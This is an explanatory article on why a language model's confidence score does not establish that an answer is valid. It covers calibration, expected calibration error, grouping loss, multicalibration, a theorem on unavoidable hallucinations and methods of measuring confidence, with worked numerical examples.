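# Why a model's confidence does not establish that its answer is valid, and how abstention can respond

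## What do confidence, calibration and validity mean?

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that a model attaches to an answer, meant as the probability that the answer is correct. Weather forecasters have long published similar numbers, and image classifiers and language models also produce them. Language models are programs that learn to continue text from large amounts of writing, which enables them to answer questions. People use the scores to decide which answers to rely on and when a system should decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. A high score is evidence that an answer is correct, but a model can also give a high score to an answer that is wrong or out of date, or when the question has no answer.

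Thomas Tuchel coached Paris Saint-Germain, the French football club, until the end of December 2020. Luis Enrique has held the job since July 2023 and was still there on 3 December 2026, according to *PSG boss Luis Enrique preparing for shock Barcelona return* (White, 2026). *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023, answered "Tuchel" when asked who coaches the club in 2026. That answer was already out of date at the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end, which the paper puts at September 2022. Outdated answers like this one do not reliably look doubtful. In the same tests, 31% of them had less uncertainty than the median correct answer, measured by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words.

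### Confidence and validity

A confidence score describes the state of the model, but whether the answer is valid depends on the world. Suppose a model that finished training in the autumn of 2020 was asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain and answered "Tuchel" with a confidence of 0.95. When the club parted with Tuchel on 29 December, the answer became wrong, but the score stayed at 0.95 because nothing inside the model had changed.

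A model can often assign a higher probability to an outdated answer than to the currently valid one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that four language models assigned to the old and new names in 8,746 changes of office holder, such as a new chief executive or head coach. Each model gave the old name the higher probability in 53% to 54% of cases. The models had not received the training that produces a chat assistant, so the exact share may not hold for commercial products.

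A confidence score may be an imperfect measure even of the model's own uncertainty. Researchers can compute a score from the probabilities of the words in an answer, or ask the model to state a number. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a stated number may reflect "learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty".

A person who asks a question wants a valid answer. An answer is valid if the question has an answer and the one given is correct for the time and circumstances that the question concerns.

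Any name given in answer to "Who coached Paris Saint-Germain in 1965?" is invalid, whatever confidence score accompanies it, because the club appointed its first manager in August 1970. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) classifies questions built on an incorrect statement as false-premise questions. Its list of problem cases also includes questions with no documented consensus answer, questions that omit key details or leave the asker's aim unclear, and questions that depend on personal opinion. Added context can make some of these answerable, such as "Who is the coach?" once the asker names a team, but it can't settle a question that has no agreed answer.

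A model can answer a question wrongly even when a correct answer exists. When asked who coaches the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, Llama-2-7B-Chat named Bilić, but the coach was Jelavić. Elbadry and colleagues found no Bilić in the club's recorded list of coaches, but they add that such lists can have gaps, so a missing name does not prove that the model invented a coach.

The last condition concerns time. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the same model named Wolf, who was governor at its training cutoff, but the correct answer was Shapiro. That question specified a year, but questions often don't, so the answer can change while the wording stays the same. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) uses 5,324 facts whose answer changed between 2001 and 2023, drawn from a collection of such facts. In that collection, the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur is Mauricio Pochettino for 2014–2019,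 José Mourinho for 2020 and Antonio Conte for 2021–2023. An examiner in 2022 using a 2016 answer key would mark "Pochettino" correct. Measured accuracy therefore depends on the date of the answer key, and so does any measure of confidence that relies on one.

### Calibration

A single outcome is not enough to check a probability. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast may still have been a good one. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid described the usual solution, which is to take all the days on which the forecaster gave a probability close to 30% and count how often it rained. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on about 30% of those days and the same agreement holds at other probabilities. Citing earlier studies, Dawid noted that experienced weather forecasters generally did well on this test.

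A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. He counted this against the theory of coherence, since no realistic forecaster would be that sure of their own record. A forecaster's belief that they are calibrated is therefore weak evidence that they are, and someone has to compare the forecasts with what happened.

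For a model that answers questions, the condition is

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence, of which 80 should be correct. This fraction is defined over a whole population of questions, so calibration depends on which questions are included. For example, the factuality test in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* leaves out claims whose truth changes over time. A calibration figure from such a test therefore doesn't show whether a model is calibrated on questions like who currently coaches a football team.

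A finite test seldom contains many answers with exactly the same score, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, and a large gap may matter little if the bin holds very few.

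Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the numbers into account. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Here is the calculation for an invented test of 100 answers.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
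|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.60 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| High | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| All | 100 | 0.69 | 61 | 0.61 | | ECE = 0.12 |

The model is underconfident in the low bin and overconfident in the high one, where a reader is most likely to trust it. The single figure of 0.12 does not show this. It also depends on the choice of bins. If all 100 answers went into one bin, the gap would be |0.61 − 0.69| = 0.08, because underconfidence at the bottom would partly cancel overconfidence at the top. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, warn that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased and that many variants exist. Published figures are comparable only if the researchers computed them the same way.

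With this measure, Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become less well calibrated. A 2005 study had found that the networks of that time were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network of a 2016 design on a task that sorts pictures into 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Part of their explanation is that after a large network has learned to classify nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the error measure by raising the network's confidence. They also found that rescaling all the network's raw scores by one number, fitted on held-out examples, often corrected the problem. This changes the confidence but not the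 chosen answers.

The finding did not hold for all later networks. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that several of the newest families were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Neither model size nor the amount of training data fully explained the difference. Calibration should therefore be measured for each model on each kind of question, since a result for neural networks in general is not much of a guide.

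*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for the confidence that four language models stated when asked. The researchers then fitted a correction that maps each stated level to the accuracy observed at that level, and ECE fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. The correction changed the confidence values but left all the answers, including the wrong ones, as they were.

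### Calibration and discrimination

The same repair on the invented test relabels the low bin 0.40 and the high bin 0.70. The calibration error on those 100 answers falls to zero, although the model has learned nothing about any question.

Dawid's paper describes an extreme case, a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a given day. The model in the table was right 61 times in 100, so suppose it gave every answer a confidence of 0.61. Because exactly 61% of those answers are correct, the reliability diagram would have one point, on the diagonal, and the ECE would be 0. But correct and wrong answers would have the same score, so a reader with time to check ten answers couldn't use the scores to choose which ones to check.

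The base-rate forecaster lacks discrimination, which is a score's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of its numerical values. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

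The base-rate forecaster has an AUROC of 0.5. The original model in the table is worse calibrated but has a higher AUROC, about 0.62 if every answer carries its bin's average confidence. A model that gave 0.52 to every correct answer and 0.51 to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 but would be badly calibrated.

Good ranking matters when someone is choosing which answers to send for checking, while calibration matters when they are weighing a 5% risk against a 20% risk and need the numbers themselves to be right. An outdated answer key undermines measures of both, because they depend on marking answers correct or wrong.

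### Abstention

A system that doubts its answer can abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer, for example by replying "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 data sets for testing abstention, uses nearly the same definition, and its cases include unknown answers, false premises and outdated information. Abstaining lowers coverage, the share of questions a system answers, and is meant to lower selective risk, the error rate on the questions it answers.

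*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), distinguishes three reasons for a system to decline to answer. The query may be ambiguous, incomplete, or beyond what anyone could know. The model may have too little confidence in its response. Finally, an answer may conflict with human values by compromising safety, privacy or fairness.

The survey turns this into a rule. For a query x and a proposed response y, the designer supplies three functions with values from 0 to 1:

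- a(x), how far the query is answerable;
- c(x, y), the model's confidence in the response;
- h, how well the query and the response accord with human values.

If any of the three is 0, the system abstains fully. If all are 1, it returns the response. For values in between, the designer chooses how to combine them, for instance by a weighted average or a threshold. The system may then partially abstain by saying something like "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...".

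A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent does so because of h. It may have all the information and be highly confident in it, so the refusal doesn't show that it lacks knowledge. Such safety refusals are separate from the abstention that bears on confidence, which comes from a (the question has no answer) or c (the system lacks the knowledge to answer it). The two kinds can be hard to tell apart from the response alone, because "I can't help with that" fits either, and some of the methods that Wen and colleagues survey identify abstention by matching keywords.

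The rule works well for the football question about the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 1965, provided the designer has a function a that detects the false premise. The question about 2026 is harder because it is answerable and harmless, so the decision depends only on c. Wen and colleagues treat events after the training cutoff as a limit of the model's knowledge, so they also leave these to c. If the model's confidence in "Tuchel" is high, the system returns the name.

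## Why can a calibrated model still be wrong about the answer in hand?

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 900 right. The model is then perfectly calibrated at that score. Suppose also that 800 of the questions are about settled matters, such as the date of a battle, and the other 200 are about matters that change, such as who holds an office. These invented figures show how the correct answers to the two kinds of question could add up to 900.

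| Kind of question | Answers at 0.9 | Accuracy | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 800 | 97% | 776 | 24 |
| Changing | 200 | 62% | 124 | 76 |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |

All the answers have the same score, but an answer about a changing matter is almost 13 times as likely to be wrong as one about a settled matter.

### From an average to a single answer

The reasoning from this example has four steps:

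1. Calibration at 0.9 is a property of a set of answers.
2. Each answer in the set is either correct or wrong. Calibration fixes the number of wrong answers but doesn't identify them.
3. The set contains smaller groups, whose accuracies can differ widely as long as they average 90%.
4. The average depends on how many answers each group contributes, so it can change when people ask a different mix of questions.

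Calibration describes a set of answers, so the only information it gives about any one answer is that the answer belongs to that set. Höltgen (2026) writes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration gives the number of events that will occur "without telling you which ones".

The mix of questions also affects calibration. If the same model answers 500 questions of each kind, again all at 0.9 confidence, it gets 485 settled questions and 310 changing ones right, or 795 out of 1,000. Its accuracy at 0.9 falls to 79.5%, although the model and its accuracy on each kind of question haven't changed. A tester using the earlier mix would correctly report perfect calibration, while a tester using this one would correctly report overconfidence of 10.5 percentage points.

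Real models also show this dependence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several sets of questions, models stated an average confidence of 88% and were correct 79% of the time. But on an easy level of one test, they stated 80.5% and were correct 92.0% of the time. With enough easy questions like these, the models could have appeared underconfident overall instead of overconfident.

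Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a name to the error that calibration misses. They start from the average squared difference between a score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and split it into three parts:

- calibration loss, which is the squared gap between the score and the average accuracy at that score;
- grouping loss, which measures how far the true probabilities of individual cases spread around that average;
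- irreducible loss, the randomness that would remain even if the model gave every case its true probability.

In the 1,000-answer example, the calibration loss is zero. If all questions of the same kind have the same chance of a correct answer, the grouping loss is 0.8 × (0.97 − 0.90)² + 0.2 × (0.62 − 0.90)² = 0.0196. Its square root, 0.14, is the typical distance between an answer's score and the accuracy for its kind of question. A correction that maps each score to a new score can't reduce this loss, because it gives every answer scored 0.9 the same new score.

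Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, looked for the same problem in language models. They asked Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and computed its confidence from how well its repeated answers agreed. Over all 5,000 people, confidence was close to accuracy. When they separated people by nationality, calibration was still satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

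### The reference-class problem

To turn a frequency into a probability for one case, someone has to choose which cases to count, a difficulty philosophers call the reference-class problem. The question "Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain?" belongs to the class of questions the model answers with 0.9 confidence, where accuracy is 90%, but also to the class of questions about facts that change, where accuracy is 62%. It also belongs to narrower classes, such as questions about French football, each of which may have a different accuracy.

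Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, applies the problem to the risk scores that officials use in decisions about people. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people in eight equally large groups, defined by race, age and sex. The algorithm is calibrated within each race and each age group, but not within each sex. Emily is a white 20-year-old woman with a score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20. All four figures are accurate, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose which one to use for Emily.

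The narrowest class contains only the case in hand, so it has no track record. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that data allow us to measure averages over sufficiently large classes, but not individual probabilities. Requiring calibration in every possible class doesn't help either, because only a model that makes no errors could pass. As Hu notes, anyone could put all of a model's errors into one class, and the model would be miscalibrated there.

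### Multicalibration

A practical reply is to require calibration in many groups, though not in all of them. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, called this multicalibration. The designer chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. The scores are multicalibrated if, for every group S in the collection and every score v,

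|v − accuracy among the members of S with score v| ≤ α,

with small exceptions for scores that very few members have.

One common procedure starts from existing scores and searches for a group and a score where the gap between the score and the observed accuracy is too large. It replaces that score with the observed accuracy for the group, and repeats until no large gap remains. In the 1,000-answer example, the procedure would change the scores of the 800 "settled" answers to 0.97 and those of the 200 "changing" answers to 0.62. This would remove the whole grouping loss of 0.0196 and let a reader see which answers were risky.

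Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed multicalibration to protect people from unfair predictions. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applied it to language models by grouping prompts, and this substantially improved both the error and the calibration of existing confidence scores.

The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. A designer can list very many groups, but each must be large enough to measure, because the number of labelled examples needed grows only slowly as groups are added but rapidly as the smallest group shrinks. In a first analysis, which they later improve, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues bound this number by log(number of groups) ÷ (α⁶γ⁶), where γ is the smallest group's share of the population.

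Confidence can still be badly miscalibrated within a group that nobody listed. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a clear case in scores they had already multicalibrated by topic. Among computer-security answers with a confidence of 70–80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. They then split these answers by the model's written reasoning. Accuracy was only 50.0% where the reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% for the rest, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

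Fedorova and colleagues added groups of this kind to the collection, which reduced squared error by 4.5–15.0% on four sets of questions compared with using topics alone. But someone had to think of looking at the reasoning to find these groups, and other groups could remain hidden within them.

Multicalibration can also help when the mix of questions changes. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) and *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) both describe conditions under which the guarantee holds for a new population. Roughly, the collection must be able to express the change as a reweighting of the old population. The move from an 80–20 mix to an even one meets this condition because it only multiplies the weight of settled questions by 0.625 and the weight of changing questions by 2.5. The new scores of 0.97 and 0.62 would still be accurate.

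That result assumes accuracy within each group stays the same. If more office holders leave their posts after the training cutoff, accuracy on the changing questions could fall below 62%, and the corrected score of 0.62 would be too high. Reweighting the old questions cannot account for this change because some of the old answers are no longer correct, so correcting the scores again would require newly marked answers.

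### A theorem about unavoidable errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model with one kind of calibration must make some mistakes. Their result concerns pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that produces an assistant. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible text and generates text by drawing from this distribution.

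The idea is to turn the model into a classifier that decides whether a text is valid. If the model can't separate valid texts from errors, it will also generate errors. The proof uses the following quantities:

- V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible but wrong ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p is the distribution of the training text, which the proof assumes to contain no errors. p̂ is the model's own distribution.
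- err is the probability that a text the model generates belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the error rate on an "is it valid?" test. Half the test consists of valid texts drawn from p, and half consists of errors drawn from E with equal probability. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that p̂ gives to all the accepted texts and the total that p gives to them.

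The theorem is then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. A wrong text that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Such mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Now suppose the classifier rejects valid texts. Doubling their share of the test gives their total probability under p. The model's total probability for the rejected texts differs from this by at most δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, because there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to wrong texts. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

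Suppose, for example, that the training distribution always gives a certain person's correct birthday, and that "I don't know" also counts as valid. There are 2 valid responses and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. The table compares three simple models.

| Model | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
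| Always gives the correct date | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | none | 0 |

The model that spreads its probability over all the dates is calibrated in the sense of δ, but it is almost always wrong. Without knowing the birthday, a model can avoid errors only by giving up this kind of calibration. The model that always abstains, for example, makes no errors but differs from the training distribution as much as possible.

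Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gives the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a single factor would improve its predictions of the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which the training loss changes as this factor moves away from 1. Training that reduces the loss should therefore remove most of the difference if the model is flexible enough to make such a simple change.

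### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also apply their theorem to arbitrary facts, which a model cannot infer from patterns in the data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the publication year of a novel, which a model must learn from examples, with the inequality 2.345754 < 8.754, which follows from a rule.

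A pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

Facts in the training data can be used to estimate the errors a model will make on facts outside it, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If 20% of the items in a large sample appear only once, the next item has roughly a 20% chance of being one that the sample doesn't contain, because a source that yields many one-off items has many more still to find. When the next item is a birthday missing from the training data, a calibrated model can only spread its probability over the 365 possible dates, 364 of which are wrong.

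The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E|min − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

In this bound, sr is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, N is the number of training examples, and |E|min is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With sr = 0.20, 364 wrong dates, a billion examples and δ = 0, the bound is about 19%. With a million examples it falls to about 8%, so the simple 20% figure is a large-sample approximation. When facts appear many times in the training data, as country capitals do, sr is close to zero and the bound is uninformative.

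Miao and Kearns tested an earlier version of this result in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They trained simple word-pair models on facts about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The rate didn't reach 100% partly because miscalibration also rose, which lowers the bound.

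Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. In tests on larger language models, the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. The results fit the theorem's trade-off between errors and calibration, although the models and data were much simpler than those used for commercial assistants.

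Later training can change both sides of this trade-off. Kalai and colleagues expect a well-behaved assistant to be poorly calibrated in the sense of δ, because it should abstain where the training text would have contained a fact. They argue that errors persist in assistants partly because most tests reward guessing, and propose changing how those tests are graded.

### Two kinds of calibration

The earlier examples concerned the calibration of answer confidence. The theorem uses the word differently, because δ compares two distributions over texts.

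The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a model that shows how much the two kinds of calibration can differ. The model memorises every answer in the training data. For any other question, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the possible answers. This model has δ = 0 and makes errors at about the rate that the theorem predicts. But when it gives a birthday that was not in the training data, its probability for that date is at most 1/365. If it reported that number as its confidence, nobody would have a reason to trust the date. The theorem therefore shows that a calibrated pretrained model will generate false statements, but not that it will attach high confidence to them.

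A model can have a low calibration error for answer confidence and still make many errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, which gives it a calibration error of zero. If the model were always right but still stated 0%, its calibration error would be the worst possible.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked models the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share of answers with the most common meaning as the confidence score. Pretrained models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly. They were no longer reliably calibrated after reinforcement learning had turned them into assistants, or when they reasoned step by step before answering. A pretrained model's calibration is therefore a poor guide to the calibration of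 the assistant built from it.

The theorem also leaves out errors caused by facts that change later, which matter most for unstable knowledge. It assumes that the training text is valid, as "Tuchel coaches Paris Saint-Germain" was when people wrote it. Many articles repeated that statement, so the share of facts that appear only once in the training text does not reflect the risk that it will become outdated.

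### Does a calibrated 0.9 justify a credence of 0.9?

The argument from averages faces a strong objection. People can't know in advance which answers are wrong, so they have to act on a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. If 90% of the answers with a certain score are correct, and someone knows nothing else about the answer in front of them, the evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.9. Evidence that falls short of proof can only justify a credence, so it seems unfair to criticise calibration for failing to guarantee that a particular answer is correct.

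The objection is right when the answer comes from the population on which someone measured calibration and the person knows nothing else relevant. Höltgen's work shows why the credence is useful there. If all errors are equally harmful, calibrated scores let a person predict the total harm from a policy's errors, though not which answers will be wrong.

Suppose relying on a wrong answer causes a loss of 5 units, while checking an answer causes a loss of 1 and always reveals an error. At a confidence of 0.9, the expected loss from relying on an answer is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so relying on it is better than checking. Over the original 1,000 answers, the predicted loss is 500, which matches the actual loss because 100 answers are wrong. The credence of 0.9 was justified for each of the 100 wrong answers, as it was for the 900 correct ones.

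If the answers come from a different population, even the predicted total cost can be wrong. With an even mix of settled and changing questions, the predicted cost is still 500, but 205 answers are wrong and the actual cost is 1,025. Past calibration supports predictions about new cases only if they resemble a fair sample of the old ones. When they do, the support can be strong. Höltgen calculates that if average confidence differed from accuracy by 0.2 over a whole population, only about 0.4% of samples of 500 cases would show a difference below 0.05. That calculation doesn't apply when users ask different kinds of questions than the testers did, or when the correct answers have changed since the test.

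The other condition fails more often, because people normally know what their questions are about. Someone who asks for the current coach of a football club knows that coaches change. If they also know the accuracy for each kind of question, their credence in the answer should be 0.62, even though the score is still 0.9 and calibrated over the original 1,000 answers. They would then check the 200 answers about changing matters and rely on the other 800. The total cost would fall from 500 to 320: 200 for checking and 120 for the 24 remaining errors.

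This is consistent with the principle behind the objection. Hu cites the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's recommendation to use one's total evidence, and the subject of a question is part of that evidence. But people often know relevant facts when nobody has measured the model's accuracy in cases where those facts hold. For example, someone may know that a club lost its last six matches and that newspapers expect the coach to leave. They have good reason to lower their credence below 0.9, but no measured figure to replace it with. Looking up the coach's name may be easier than estimating the probability that the model is right.

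## How is confidence measured, and how often is it high when the answer is wrong?

The examples so far took a score of 0.9 as given. Researchers have five common methods for getting such a score from a language model. These methods can give different scores to the same answer, and each misses some errors.

A geography question makes them easier to compare. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral-7B, a small open model, correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean. When the prompt also asked for replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision", the model answered "Pacific Ocean". The probabilities for this question below are invented.

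### Five kinds of confidence score

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and they assign a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a model writes "Indian" with a probability of 0.64 and then "Ocean" with a probability of 0.98. The probability of the whole answer is the product, about 0.63. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead:

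confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T),

where T is the number of tokens. This gives 0.79 here. Some researchers use only the first token, which gives 0.64.

Token probabilities depend on wording as well as on facts. If the model might equally have begun with "The" or "It", those alternatives lower the probability of "Indian", even though the answer would have been the same. Outsiders also can't compute this score for many commercial models, because the companies don't release the probabilities.

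In another method, the researcher shows the model a question and the model's proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability of "True" as the confidence score, known as P(True). Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described this method in 2022 in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits this early work with showing that models can express calibrated confidence when the prompt is suitable. The method's weakness is that the same model gives and judges the answer, so a model that has wrongly learned that the Java Trench is in the Pacific will probably mark "Pacific Ocean" as true.

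Models also tend to be more confident in answers that appear to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open models were up to 26% more confident in an answer they had given than in the same answer when it appeared to come from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score improved calibration by up to 26%, without retraining.

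Verbalised confidence is the simplest score to obtain. When prompted, the model gives an answer and a number, usually from 0 to 100, so the method works with any model that can follow instructions. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that the number may partly reflect how the prompt is framed.

A model's stated confidence can also be crude. One test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the correct probability. Six chat models gave round numbers in 91% of their answers, while five models that reason at length before answering did so in 61%. Claude Haiku 3, a small Anthropic model from 2024, stated 80% confidence on average for guesses with a 53% chance of being right. Its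 stated confidence barely changed with the difficulty of the question, so its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty.

A fourth kind of score measures agreement among repeated samples. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. Semantic entropy measures how much these answers differ in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Nature* in 2024. Here are five invented samples for the Java Trench question.

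| Sample | Answer | Meaning group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indian Ocean | Indian |
| 2 | The Indian Ocean | Indian |
| 3 | It lies in the Indian Ocean | Indian |
| 4 | Pacific Ocean | Pacific |
| 5 | It is part of the Pacific | Pacific |

Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, a judgement that researchers usually leave to another model. The group shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is

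−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

The entropy would be 0, which counts as high confidence, if all five answers had the same meaning, and ln 5, or about 1.61, if they had five different meanings. A word-for-word comparison would also give 1.61 for the samples in the table because no two are identical. Grouping the answers by meaning removes the effect of differences in wording. The simpler score that Nakkiran and colleagues used, the share of answers in the largest group, would be 0.6 here.

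Sampling cannot expose an error that the model repeats every time, because five identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers that post-trained models had given with a token probability of at least 0.95, then sampled ten more answers to each question. In 68.4% of these cases, the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

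The last kind of score comes from the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. To build a hidden-state probe, researchers record the activations for many answers, label each answer correct or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. The classifier can then score new answers. *HACK* uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations to a number between 0 and 1. It takes the activations from the model's 15th layer at the last token.

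Training a probe requires access to the model's activations and a set of answers marked right or wrong, and any mistake in the answer key affects what the probe learns. Simhi and colleagues found that a probe detected a model's errors better when trained on examples chosen for that model than on a general collection. With suitable examples, researchers can train probes for narrower purposes, such as detecting facts that have changed.

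### How post-training changes confidence

Calibration histograms in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) show that the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions. After post-training, the match was clearly worse on the same questions. Similarly, Nakkiran and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made agreement-based confidence unreliable.

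Huang and colleagues measured how post-training affects confident errors. They gave 22,267 factual questions to the pretrained and post-trained versions of five open models and scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The table shows the answers that scored at least 0.95.

| Model | Pretrained: answers | Wrong | Post-trained: answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 97 (4%) | 5,499 | 1,366 (25%) |
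| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 50 (3%) | 6,908 | 1,768 (26%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 38 (3%) | 5,592 | 596 (11%) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 56 (3%) | 5,326 | 560 (11%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 104 (4%) | 8,788 | 2,061 (23%) |

After post-training, confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Part of the increase came from models giving two to four times as many answers a high score. The share of these high-scoring answers that were wrong also rose, from 3–4% to 11–26%. Overall accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, far too little to explain the change.

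The chat format, which marks user and assistant turns, accounts for some of this. When Huang and colleagues gave the post-trained models the same plain prompts as the pretrained ones, confident errors fell but were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the pretrained versions. The exact multiples are uncertain because the counts in this test don't match those in the main comparison (63 instead of 97 for the pretrained Mistral-7B, for example), but all three models tested made more confident errors after post-training.

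Post-training also made semantic entropy worse at separating correct from wrong answers. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 in the pretrained models to 0.51 in the post-trained ones, barely better than chance. Someone who switches from token probabilities to sampling in order to avoid overconfidence may therefore gain little.

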